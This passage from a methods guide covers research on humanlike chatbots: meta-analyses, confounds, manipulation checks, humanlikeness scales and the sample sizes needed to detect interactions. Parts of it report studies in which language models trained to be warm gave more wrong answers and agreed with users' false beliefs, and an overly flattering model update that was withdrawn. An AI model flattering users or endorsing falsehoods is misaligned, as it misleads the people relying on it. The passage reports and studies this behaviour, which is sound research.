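Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be skeptical of machines but buy from them as they would from people. That is plausible on average, but the evidence on chatbots is limited. Only seven results concerned behavior toward a company that used a chatbot, and their average has a margin of error of about 0.2, larger than most of the effects in the table. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, find a similar pattern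 outside marketing. In practical matters, people can behave toward artificial partners much as they do toward humans, but they show less moral concern for them and attribute social qualities to them less strongly.

Results vary widely around the averages, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. Some of this variation is sampling error, since a small study's result can be far off by chance. The rest reflects real differences in machines, tasks, people and outcomes. Even after Gelbrich's team accounted for about twenty features of the chatbot studies, the true effects still had a standard deviation of about 0.21. Around a typical correlation of −0.10, most of them would fall between −0.5 and +0.3, which means that people much prefer a human in some situations and clearly prefer the chatbot in others.

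### Names, faces and the gaps between studies

Gelbrich and colleagues used meta-regression to explain the variation, testing whether studies with a certain feature tend to have larger or smaller effects. A positive figure in the table means the feature reduces the machine's disadvantage.

| Change in the correlation | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine has a name | +0.217 | +0.189 | +0.036 (not significant) |
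| One more point of humanlike appearance (1 to 9) | +0.031 | −0.045 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Bad outcome for the customer | +0.168 | +0.192 | +0.155 |
| Embarrassing situation | +0.061 (not significant) | +0.401 | +0.008 (not significant) |

The researchers call all of these contingencies, but they measure different things. A bad outcome can come from a person or a machine, so the third row describes an interaction in the sense used throughout. It suggests that replacing a person with a chatbot does less harm when the news is bad, as Garvey and colleagues found in experiments on poor offers. In the second row, only the machine's appearance varies, because the person always looks human. That row therefore shows an effect of humanlike design itself, measured against a human baseline. It does not show whether a face changes how people react to errors or flattery.

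For chatbots, the relationship between appearance and responses was U-shaped. The published coefficients put the least favorable responses at just under 6 on the nine-point scale. Gelbrich and colleagues suspect that cartoonish or stylized characters distract people who only want to type a question, and they recommend a simple icon. The dip resembles Mori's uncanny valley, but it occurs at a lower level of human likeness and did not appear for robots, which were the subject of Mori's hypothesis.

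The figure for names is hard to take at face value. Across studies, a name seems to remove most of a chatbot's disadvantage, but in the investment experiment, calling the chatbot "David" hardly changed how humanlike it seemed. Names may matter more in a shop than in investment advice. But researchers who name their chatbot may also write it better replies, choose an easier task or compare it with a less impressive employee, and a meta-regression can adjust for these differences only if someone has coded them.

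A difference between studies is weaker evidence of moderation than an interaction within one study. Suppose one study finds that trust in a humanlike chatbot falls 40 points after an error among airline customers, and another finds that trust in a plain chatbot falls 20 points among bank customers. The humanlike design could explain the difference, but so could the customers or the seriousness of the errors. If a single study randomly assigns customers to a humanlike or plain chatbot, and to an error or no error, all four groups have the same task and their customers differ only by chance.

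The chatbot studies had about 69,000 participants, but everyone in a given study usually met a chatbot with the same name and face. For these features the sample is therefore 72 studies, which is small for a model with about twenty features. Some features also occur together too often to separate their effects. Gelbrich and colleagues left the year of publication out of the main chatbot model because it overlapped too much with other study characteristics. When they tested it separately, newer chatbots did better, but researchers also run newer studies differently. Their search ended in June 2023, so it mostly covers chatbots from before large language models became common.

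Averaging the interaction effects from factorial experiments would be a better way to study moderation. The comparisons would then be made within each study, so differences between airline and bank customers would matter much less. Gelbrich and colleagues instead averaged differences between machines and people, which suited their question.

### Whether a machine must seem human to seem warm

The same group extended its data to November 2025. In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,191 effect sizes from 354 studies, this time including correlations between customers' responses. They wanted to know whether perceived humanlikeness is a mediator, meaning that a machine seems cold and incompetent because it doesn't seem human, or whether people form impressions of humanlikeness, warmth and competence in parallel.

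The pooled correlations between having a machine and perceiving humanlikeness, warmth and competence were −0.597, −0.251 and −0.133, respectively. Perceived humanlikeness and warmth correlated at 0.752. If humanlikeness were the only route to warmth, the correlation between having a machine and perceiving warmth should be about −0.597 × 0.752 = −0.45. The actual correlation of −0.251 is much weaker, so machines seem warmer than their low humanlikeness would predict. The model with humanlikeness as the only route fitted the data badly, while the side-by-side model fitted well.

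Miederer and colleagues conclude that humanlikeness may not be necessary for warmth and competence. However, their model comparison doesn't rule out that humanlikeness increases warmth. Their preferred model allows the two to correlate strongly without specifying why. A model in which humanlikeness increases warmth, and machines also affect warmth in some other way, would fit these correlations equally well. Data on two key relationships are also sparse, with only five results linking humanlikeness with warmth and only one, from 205 people, linking it with what customers intend to do.

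The moderator in this meta-analysis was the risk involved in the task. The risk could be a bad outcome (as with financial advice), harm to the customer's self-esteem (as when a tutor corrects mistakes), or loss of status in front of bystanders. Each cell gives the machine's disadvantage in tasks without the risk, then in tasks with it.

| Perception | Poor result | Hurt self-esteem | Loss of status before others |
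|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | −0.603, −0.376 | −0.641, −0.483 | −0.555, −0.542 (no significant difference) |
| Warmth | −0.233, −0.258 (no significant difference) | −0.266, −0.189 | −0.199, −0.375 |
| Competence | −0.167, −0.057 | −0.163, +0.026 | −0.141, −0.418 |

Humanlikeness is an outcome in this table. The same kind of machine seems closer to human when the task could hurt someone's pride, perhaps because not judging people is an attractive human quality. Machines seem colder and much less competent when other people are watching the customer. Miederer and colleagues suggest that customers fumble with an unfamiliar machine in these situations and then blame it.

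The significance tests probably make these differences look more certain than they are, because they treat the pooled correlations as if they came from one large sample and leave out the variation between studies. Most of the data also come from the earlier meta-analysis, so agreement between the two meta-analyses is not independent confirmation.

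## Separating humanlikeness from what changes with it

Random assignment makes an experiment's groups of users comparable, but the chatbots they talk to may still differ in more than humanlikeness. Suppose the railway instructs a language model to be more humanlike. When a passenger asks for the next train to York, the plain version gives a time and a platform. Emma, the humanlike version, calls it a great question, gives the time but not the platform, and asks whether the passenger has been to York before. If passengers prefer Emma, they may like the humanlike manner, the praise or the longer reply. If they don't, the reason may be the missing platform.

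An unintended difference like this is a confound, because it offers another explanation for the result. In the six-country experiment, for example, the humanlike chatbot wrote more than the plain one, although nobody had instructed it to. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that people sent it more messages partly because they and the chatbot kept prompting each other to write more. A chatbot that wrote as much but had no name or warmth might have had the same effect.

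Adjusting for length afterwards wouldn't solve this, because users who enjoy the chat write more and get longer replies. A third group with a plain but equally talkative chatbot would give a clearer answer. Even then it would be hard to say which humanlike feature mattered, because the researchers changed the chatbot's name, emoji, slang and reply speed together.

Whether a side effect is a problem depends on the question. A railway choosing between two finished chatbots wants to know their total effects, including any effect of long replies. But if it wants to know whether humanlikeness itself affects passengers, or changes how they react to an error, it has to control for the other differences between the chatbots.

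### When warmth brings errors

A warm manner can also make a chatbot less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its exact meaning, content or factual accuracy. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions with verifiable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

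The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions were between 4.9 and 8.6.) The content of the models' own answers changed even though the training examples had been carefully matched.

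The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877. Length changed in the opposite direction in the six-country experiment, so researchers can't assume which way it will change. But length explains little of the loss of accuracy, since Ibrahim and colleagues still found a 6.99-point increase in errors after adjusting for it.

They also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, to test whether retraining alone caused the errors. The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this test for only two models. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which makes it unlikely that retraining alone was the cause. But the cold replies were also more direct and concise, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate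 warmth, as the researchers acknowledge.

A researcher who checked a humanlike chatbot with standard tests would probably miss the problem and conclude that its accuracy had not changed. On two common benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Most of the experiments on users instructed a model to be warm instead of retraining it. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructions, and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy than with retraining. All five of their models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

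We can roughly estimate how much such errors could distort a study of trust. In the first invented table, a wrong answer from the plain chatbot lowered trust by 20 points. Suppose Emma's warmth had no effect on passengers but made 7.43 more answers in every hundred wrong. If passengers noticed every error, average trust would fall by 0.0743 × 20, or about 1.5 points, and the railway might blame Emma's manner. That drop is small, but many effects in this field are also small.

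Side effects are harder to rule out when testing for moderation, because their size can depend on the situation. The gap in errors between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points when a question came with an expression of sadness. An experiment might therefore find that warmth increases trust less among sad users than among cheerful ones. Mood would seem to change how people respond to warmth, even if the difference arose only because the warm chatbot gave sad users more wrong answers.

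Experiments that cross warmth with agreement have a similar problem. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because the warm models agreed with the belief. A warm chatbot instructed to stay balanced may therefore agree more than a neutral one with the same instructions, in which case warmth and agreement no longer vary independently. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on family quarrels by writing every reply in advance.

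### Fixed scripts and single cues

A fixed script keeps a model's answers the same when its manner changes. In *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), 785 people watched one of eight videos in which a woman planned a vacation with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four voices: a basic synthetic voice, a more advanced one, a recording of a man, or the same recording edited to sound robotic. The words were identical in all eight videos. The researchers also played the synthetic voices aloud and re-recorded them so that every voice had similar background noise.

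One of the four voices, an edited recording, still differed from the others in more than humanlikeness. In comments at the end, 32 people complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant, and nobody said this about the other voices. In a pretest, 216 people had rated short clips from artificial to lifelike, and all four voices had differed clearly, as intended. But the pretest didn't include a question about pleasantness, so the researchers learned of this problem too late.

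Haresamudram and colleagues left the edited voice, which was flawed, out of their main analysis. The remaining voices changed how humanlike Otto seemed but had no significant effect on trust. With the edited voice included, scores on one of the two trust scales differed significantly between voices (p = 0.039, compared with 0.051 without it). These p-values are too close to show that the edited voice mattered much, but someone who read only the 0.039 result would have concluded that a humanlike voice affects trust.

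A drawback of the scripts is that participants watched somebody else's conversation. A scripted assistant can't respond to what a particular user says, which may be a large part of what makes a chatbot seem human. Researchers can instead keep the conversation live and match only the information, as Sun and Wang did by giving all their agents the same facts about driverless cars. But they also told the neutral agents to use "concise, structured language" and the complimentary ones to be conversational, so the agents could select and present those facts differently. The conversations also varied in length.

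A stricter method is to write the factual answer first and then add humanlike wording around it. Emma would give the same sentence about the refund as the plain chatbot, with a greeting before and a good wish after. The replies would still differ in length, so a third version could add neutral text of the same length as Emma's additions, such as a reminder of the ticket office's opening hours.

Changing one cue at a time shows which part of a humanlike design matters. The investment experiment did this with a photo, a name and a writing style. Conjoint analysis compares features on a larger scale. People judge several product profiles that combine different features, and researchers use those judgments to calculate how much each feature contributes. In *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI*, Reuter, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) ran two such analyses online, varying name, appearance,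 voice and communication style. They chose these features after finding in a review that studies defined and measured humanlikeness very inconsistently.

Voice and communication style significantly affected how humanlike a system seemed, and voice had a slightly stronger effect on how trustworthy it seemed. Overall, people found the more humanlike systems more trustworthy. This appears to contradict *Talking body*, where the voice had no significant effect on trust. The format may explain the difference. In conjoint studies, people judge several versions, which draws their attention to whatever varies. Each viewer of Otto saw only one version, which is closer to what a railway's passengers would experience.

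The four features that Reuter and colleagues analyzed were all aspects of humanlike design, so the results can't show whether a voice changes people's reaction to an error. Researchers could test this by adding accuracy as a fifth feature and estimating its interaction with voice. But participants would still be imagining an error rather than experiencing one, such as finding that their ticket is invalid.

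### What a manipulation check can show

After the chats about driverless cars, Sun and Wang asked participants to rate how encouraging, affirmative, warm, friendly, complimentary and polite the agent had been. The complimentary agents averaged 4.97 out of 7 and the neutral ones 4.81, only 0.16 points apart. In a pretest with 98 other people, the difference had been 0.70 points (5.22 against 4.52).

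Sun and Wang report the smaller difference as significant (F = 6.39, p = 0.012), but their figures are inconsistent. Each average has a standard error of 0.11, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.11² + 0.11²), or about 0.16. The difference is about that size, which implies an F of about 1. An F of 6.39 would require a difference of about 0.39 points. In the check on whether the agent adapted its opinions, the reported F is instead lower than the averages and standard errors imply (4.53 rather than about 9.6). At least one number in each check must be wrong.

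The experiment still found an interaction, despite the weak check. Sun and Wang assigned the agents at random, and praise can influence people who don't remember it when they fill in a questionnaire. The six adjectives also weren't ideal for detecting praise, because a neutral chatbot can be polite and friendly too. But if participants hardly noticed the compliments, it is less clear that compliments caused the interaction, and the difference in formality becomes a more serious alternative explanation.

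A good check also measures what should have stayed the same. Sun and Wang don't report whether praise made the agents seem more willing to change their opinions, which would have confounded their two factors. Before their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues tested whether changing a model's relationship-seeking also changed its coherence. They had 297 people read and hold conversations with the model at seven strengths of relationship-seeking, from −1.5 to +1.5. Participants rated it on six scales of relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three scales of coherence, such as confusing to clear.

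Ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength, while coherence showed no significant trend. The researchers also ran the model on 12 benchmarks. Most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the normal model's at strengths between −1 and +1 but got worse at the two extremes, so the researchers kept only the five middle strengths for the trial. Using separate participants for the calibration also kept questions about the chatbot's warmth from influencing the people whose attachment they later measured.

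Even this check was incomplete, because participants rated coherence but not flattery, and a benchmark showed a large rise in sycophancy over the same range of strengths. Only one of the six relationship-seeking scales directly measured how humanlike the model was. The calibration is good evidence that users noticed a difference other than coherence, but weaker evidence that the difference was humanlikeness.

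### Scales and what users mention themselves

Whether a design seems to have worked can depend on the choice of measure. Robot researchers published the Godspeed scales, which remain popular, in 2009. People use them to rate a system on a five-point scale between two opposed adjectives. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion study that used three of the Godspeed scales, with four questions on anthropomorphism, five on animacy (how alive the system seems) and four on likeability. Measuring likeability separately helps researchers tell whether a design made a system more humanlike or just more likeable.

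*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used a different kind of questionnaire, with seven statements about the chatbot's mind, including whether it has free will, desires and consciousness. A passenger could enjoy how human Emma seems and still disagree with all seven.

The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize by asking about the minds and feelings of various nonhuman things. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used it alongside a Godspeed scale, which measured how participants viewed one particular system. The IDAQ is better suited to measuring a moderator because people can complete it before they interact with the chatbot.

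Text-based measures assess humanlikeness from how people describe a system, without asking them about it. AnthroScore hides the word for the system in a description and calculates whether a human pronoun such as "she" would fit better than "it". In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed humanlike behaviors either often or rarely. The researchers then collected Godspeed ratings and measured how participants described the system.

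*HumT DumT* (2025) introduced a measure that also compares the probabilities of pronouns, but scores the tone of the chatbot's own text. Earlier measures mostly counted features such as personal pronouns or set phrases. To check that their models had become warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues used a related measure, which compares how likely a text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said".

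| Measure | What it scores | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed anthropomorphism scale | Ratings between adjectives such as machinelike and humanlike | How humanlike one system seems |
| Seven statements about mind | Agreement that the system has free will, desires and so on | Belief that one system has a mind |
| IDAQ | Views about the minds of many nonhuman things | A person's general tendency |
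| Single question | One rating from machinelike to humanlike | An overall impression of one system |
| AnthroScore | The user's description of the system | How the user thinks of the system |
| HumT | The chatbot's replies | How humanlike the wording is |

These measures can disagree. In the six-country experiment, humanlike design raised ratings on a single question about humanlikeness but had no significant effect on how conscious the chatbot seemed. If the experiment had instead used a questionnaire about the chatbot's mind, the design might have seemed not to make the chatbot more humanlike.

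Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked the 1,100 participants in their ten-country study what had made the chatbot feel human or not. The table compares the qualities participants mentioned themselves, as praise or criticism, with the ratings they gave when a questionnaire named the quality.

| Quality | Mentioned unprompted | Attributed to the chatbot when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 32.1% | no question |
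| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% | no question |
| Response speed | 22.5% | no question |
| Authenticity | 18.4% | no question |
| Intelligence | 8.8% | 90% |
| Empathy | 5.5% | 78% |
| Consciousness | under 0.5% | 75% |

The researchers conclude that users judge humanlikeness by how the conversation goes rather than by abstract qualities such as consciousness, which users may consider only because a questionnaire mentions them. That is plausible, but the two columns contain responses to different questions. The open question asked for something specific about the system, so even somebody who believes the system is conscious would more naturally reply "it answered quickly" than "it is conscious."

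People also don't always know what influences them. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, yet the chatbot's warmth affected ratings of humanlikeness more than any other trait varied in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. Only experiments can show what changes users' perception, though what users mention is a good guide to what they notice.

The percentages are rough. Two researchers independently applied 38 labels to 100 participants' comments, and their average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labeled all the comments, and its average score against the human labels was 0.53 out of 1. Rare labels greatly lowered the researchers' average agreement, so the percentage for conversation flow is probably more reliable than the one for consciousness.

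Adding conversation flow and perspective-taking to the standard scales of humanlikeness would bring them closer to what users notice. But conversing smoothly and understanding what people want are also signs of a competent chatbot. If a scale includes them, a link between humanlikeness and trust may just mean that people trust a chatbot that works well.

### Several models, topics and wordings

Sun and Wang's experiment had 224 participants but only one model and one topic, driverless cars. More participants would have made the results for its four agents more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether they hold for other chatbots or a more divisive topic. Studies sample agents, topics and phrases as well as participants, and often use only one agent, topic or phrase.

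Suppose warm wordings have no effect on trust on average, but the effects of individual wordings vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the railway tests one wording on 10,000 passengers, it may measure a gain of 6 points very precisely, yet the next wording may produce a loss of 4. Testing a single wording therefore estimates the average effect of warm wordings with a margin of error of about 10 points, however many passengers take part. Testing ten wordings on 1,000 passengers each would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

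The same instruction can be a stronger treatment in one model than in another. Kirk and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to match the levels of strength in their steered Llama model, then scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Each unit of strength raised the score by 0.78 points for GPT-4o, 1.83 for Claude and 2.39 for the steered model. An experiment that finds no effect with GPT-4o may therefore have used too weak a treatment.

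Ibrahim and colleagues did better than most on this point, because accuracy fell in all five of their models. But all five learned from the same replies, which one model had rewritten using one set of instructions. The result therefore generalizes fairly well across models of that period, but less certainly across ways of being warm. A warm style based on skilled therapists, who can disagree kindly, might reduce accuracy less, and the researchers suggest trying it.

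A company can also change a model between an experiment and its replication. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the updated model was "overly flattering or agreeable". Researchers who gave the model identical instructions before and after that update would have tested two different chatbots, both called GPT-4o.

The plain chatbot can change as well. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale. An instruction to be warm is therefore added to a friendlier default now than in 2023. If people's liking rises with friendliness up to a point and then falls, as it did in the month-long trial, an instruction that once made a chatbot more appealing could now make it less appealing.

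Researchers can limit this problem by recording the exact model version, dates, settings and instructions, and by publishing the conversations so that others can measure how warm, long and accurate the replies were. They can also use a model that anyone can download, as Kirk and colleagues did, because the company can't alter a saved copy. But that model was much smaller than the leading ones, so a stable treatment may differ from what most people use.

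## How to estimate and read an interaction

If the railway ran the 2 × 2 experiment on its two chatbots with real passengers, it would get four average trust scores. Each average would be slightly off because it would depend on which passengers took part. An interaction combines all four averages and their errors, so measuring it takes more passengers than comparing two groups.

### The regression behind the table

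Researchers usually estimate an interaction with a regression, an equation that predicts the outcome from other variables:

trust = b₀ + b₁ × error + b₂ × humanlike + b₃ × (error × humanlike)

"Error" is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and "humanlike" is 0 for the plain chatbot and 1 for Emma. Their product is 1 only for passengers who got a wrong answer from Emma. In the first invented table, the plain chatbot scored 70 after a correct answer and 50 after a wrong one, while Emma scored 80 and 40. If the effects of error and design added up, Emma would score 70 − 20 + 10 = 60 after a wrong answer. She scored 40, so b₃ is 40 − 60 = −20.

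The other coefficients change meaning if researchers center the variables, coding them as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1.

| Coefficient | With 0/1 coding | With centered coding |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Trust in the plain chatbot after a correct answer: 70 | Average of the four groups: 60 |
| b₁ | Effect of an error by the plain chatbot: −20 | Effect of an error averaged over both chatbots: −30 |
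| b₂ | Effect of humanlike design after a correct answer: +10 | Effect of humanlike design averaged over both answers: 0 |
| b₃ | Interaction: −20 | Interaction: −20 |

With 0/1 coding, b₁ and b₂ are simple effects, but people often read them as main effects. A comment on Gelman's (2023) blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, describes a hospital safety study in which the researchers made this mistake. The coefficient for leadership was about +1, and its interaction with large hospital size was about −1. The researchers concluded that leadership mattered in general, and more so in small hospitals, although their estimates implied no effect in large ones. The 0.61-point gain in moral trust that Cheng and colleagues reported for agreement is also a simple effect.

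The size of b₃ depends on the coding too. If researchers use −1 and +1, the same data give −5 instead of −20. The statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the simple effects, which would make it −10. Anyone comparing interactions across papers has to check which version each paper reports.

### Why an interaction is noisier than a main effect

Let σ be the standard deviation of trust scores within each group and N the total number of passengers, divided equally among the four groups. The average score of n people has a variance of σ²/n. The variance of the difference between two groups' averages is the sum of their variances.

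A main effect compares two halves of the sample, so its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is the square root of this, or 2σ/√N. An interaction combines four quarters of the sample, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N and its standard error is 4σ/√N. With 400 passengers and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2 points for a main effect and 4 points for the interaction. It is about 2.8 points for a simple effect, which uses only two of the four groups.

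This seems to contradict Ronald Fisher, who helped invent factorial experiments and wrote that they measure interactions "with the same precision" as main effects. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the history and gives Yates's reasons for halving the interaction, one of which was to make the precision equal. Halving the interaction halves both its standard error and the effect researchers are trying to detect, so they need just as many people as before.

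A factorial design also isn't evidence that a study had enough people to test an interaction. Walwyn and colleagues describe the ISIS-2 trial, which randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. Its designers assumed that the two drugs didn't interact, which let them answer two questions with the same patients. A researcher who crosses a chatbot's name with its accuracy may also want to answer two questions with one sample, and may have chosen the sample size to detect only the main effects.

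### How many people a study needs

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that there is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. At the usual 5% threshold, this requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

Suppose an earlier study tested only the plain chatbot, with just enough people for 80% power to detect a 20-point loss of trust after an error. A new study adds Emma to test whether humanlike design changes that loss. If the interaction is k times as large as the 20-point loss, the new study needs 4/k² times as many people in total for the same power.

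| Effect of humanlike design on the 20-point loss | Interaction | Total sample, relative to the earlier study | If the earlier study had 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses it to a 20-point gain | 40 points | The same | 100 |
| Removes it | 20 points | 4 times | 400 |
| Reduces it by 70% | 14 points | 8 times | about 800 |
| Halves it | 10 points | 16 times | 1,600 |

If the loss doubles, as in the first invented table, the interaction is also 20 points, but detecting it requires four times as many people. The last two rows apply to researchers who expect Emma to reduce the effect of errors without removing it.

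Uri Simonsohn illustrated the problem on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, with a famous experiment on cartoons. In the first study, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, than while holding it between their lips. The second study tested whether the effect shrank when people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. The first study had 31 people per group, so the second needed at least 62 per group for the same power, but it had only 21. If the first study had 80% power, the second would have had 51% even with 31 people per group.

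Gelman's "16 times" refers to a different comparison. He compares an interaction with the average effect in the same experiment and assumes the interaction is half as large. This would be true if an error led to a loss of 25 points for one chatbot and 15 for the other. If the loss is instead 20 points for the plain chatbot and 10 for Emma, the average loss is 15 and the interaction is 10. Detecting the interaction then takes nine times as many people as detecting the average loss, and 16 times as many as detecting the 20-point loss in an experiment with only the plain chatbot.

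Unlike the multiples, the actual sample sizes depend on how large effects usually are. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) reports that Sommet and colleagues assumed effect sizes typical of psychology and calculated that a study needs 256 people to detect that an effect reverses, 1,024 to detect that it disappears, and 5,575 to detect that it weakens. They also examined 159 recent psychology studies and found that the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was only 18%.

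Interactions also have a poor record when other researchers repeat the work. In four large replication projects, 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Schweizer and Köppel think low power is part of the reason, because it makes a larger share of significant results false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 interactions, of which 250 are real. With 18% power, they detect 45 of the real ones and get about 38 false positives from the other 750, so only 55% of their significant results are real. With 80% power, the figure is 84%. (Schweizer and Köppel's own formula would give slightly lower figures, because it treats the prior probability as if it were odds.)

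Researchers can increase power without recruiting more people. In simulations by Sommet and colleagues, committing in advance to a one-sided test raised power by 21%, and using a planned contrast when an effect was expected to disappear in one condition raised it by 62%. The largest gain, 75%, came from mixed designs, in which each person experiences both levels of one factor. The railway could have every passenger use both Emma and the plain chatbot, but passengers would then notice the difference and might guess what the study is about.

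### The authenticity result as an example

Sun and Wang found an interaction of −0.86 points between agreement and manner on perceived authenticity. With 224 participants and a standard deviation of 1.44 in the ratings, the standard error is roughly 4 × 1.44/√224 = 0.38. The 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to −0.1, so the true interaction could be very large or negligible.

If the true interaction were exactly −0.86 points, a study of this size would find a significant interaction only about 60% of the time. It would have 80% power only for interactions of about 1.1 points or more. A replication would need about 350 people to have 80% power to detect an interaction of 0.86 points.

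These figures are approximate because the published model also adjusts for covariates, which are other characteristics that may predict the outcome. Sun and Wang used familiarity with language models, earlier attitudes to AI and interest in driverless cars. Good covariates reduce unexplained variation and make the estimate of the interaction more precise. These covariates seem to have added little precision, because the published standard errors of the four averages imply a standard error of 0.40 for the interaction, slightly larger than the approximate one.

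Sun and Wang calculated that they needed at least 128 people to detect a "medium-sized" interaction, and recruited many more. But that label understates the effect. The software they used defines medium as f = 0.25. In a balanced 2 × 2 experiment, f is the interaction divided by 4σ, so a medium interaction is a full standard deviation, or 1.44 points. Compliments would have to turn a gain of 0.72 points from agreeing into a loss of 0.72.

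An estimate that only just reaches significance is also likely to be too large. In this experiment, an interaction had to be at least about 0.75 points to be significant. If the true interaction were 0.43 points, half of what Sun and Wang found, about one in five such experiments would reach significance, and those would report an average of nearly 1 point. Anyone planning a replication should therefore assume an interaction smaller than 0.86 points. They would need about 1,400 people to detect one of 0.43 points reliably.

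The 60% figure is useful for planning, but it isn't further evidence against the result, since it follows almost directly from the p-value. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus study, quotes a rule that researchers should never use the observed effect to compute a study's power. They should instead decide how large an interaction must be to matter, then ask whether the study could have detected one of that size.

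### When an interaction is not significant

A non-significant result means only that zero is among the plausible values. If the true interaction were −0.86, about 40% of studies like Sun and Wang's would fail to detect it. The resulting papers might then report that the chatbot's manner "did not moderate" the effect of agreement, even though the data would be compatible with moderation.

The confidence interval gives the range of plausible values for the interaction. The experiment on news stories about AI found an interaction of −0.04 points between framing and chatbot design on trust, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.26. This is fairly good evidence against an interaction of half a point. An estimate of −0.04 with an interval from −1.2 to 1.1 would also be non-significant, but interactions of a full point in either direction would still be plausible.

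An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest interaction that would matter in practice, then run two tests: whether the interaction is above −margin and whether it is below +margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they can conclude that any interaction is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies between those two limits. In the news experiment, the 90% interval would be about −0.29 to 0.21. This is within a margin of 0.3 points but not 0.2, so the conclusion depends on the margin, and researchers have to choose it before they see the data.

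Showing that an interaction is negligible takes even more people than detecting a moderate one. If the true interaction is zero, a balanced 2 × 2 study needs about 3,400 people for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Very few experiments on humanlike chatbots come close to that size, so most of their null results don't establish whether the interaction is negligible.

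### Several outcomes and more than two levels

A study that tests for an interaction on trust, satisfaction, attachment and reliance is more likely to find one by chance than a study that tests only one outcome. *For whom and under what circumstances do school-based energy balance behavior interventions work?*, a review of moderators in health research, puts the probability of at least one false positive at about 5% for one test, 10% for two and 14% for three. With ten independent tests, it is 40%.

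The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Sun and Wang's interaction had a p-value of 0.033, which is above the corrected threshold for even two tests, 0.025. Cheng and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the largest p-value with 0.05, the next largest with a slightly lower threshold, and so on. Once a p-value meets its threshold, it and all smaller ones count as significant.

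Either correction makes real interactions harder to detect. For one 2 × 2 experiment with a yes-or-no outcome, *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) calculated that detecting the two main effects and the interaction would take 720 people without a correction and 1,056 with one. Choosing a single main outcome in advance requires fewer participants, and researchers can still report the other outcomes if they label them exploratory.

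A 2 × 2 study can also miss a curved relationship, such as the uncanny valley. Suppose an error lowers trust by 20 points in a plain chatbot, 35 in a moderately humanlike one and 20 in a very humanlike one. A study of only the plain and very humanlike chatbots would find an interaction of zero, and a narrow confidence interval might make that result look reliable. Adding the middle version would reveal the curve. But with the same total sample, each group would be smaller, so the study would need 50% more people to compare the two extremes as precisely as before.

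When a study measures humanlikeness with ratings instead of varying the AI's design, using the usual product term means assuming that each extra point changes the effect of an error by the same amount. Rohrer and Arslan note that this assumption can be wrong, and that the estimate can mislead where there are few data. If hardly anybody rates Emma 1 out of 7, the regression's estimate of how such people would react to an error comes almost entirely from people who gave other ratings. Plotting the raw data separately for low, middle and high ratings helps reveal both problems.

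### Interactions that disappear on another scale

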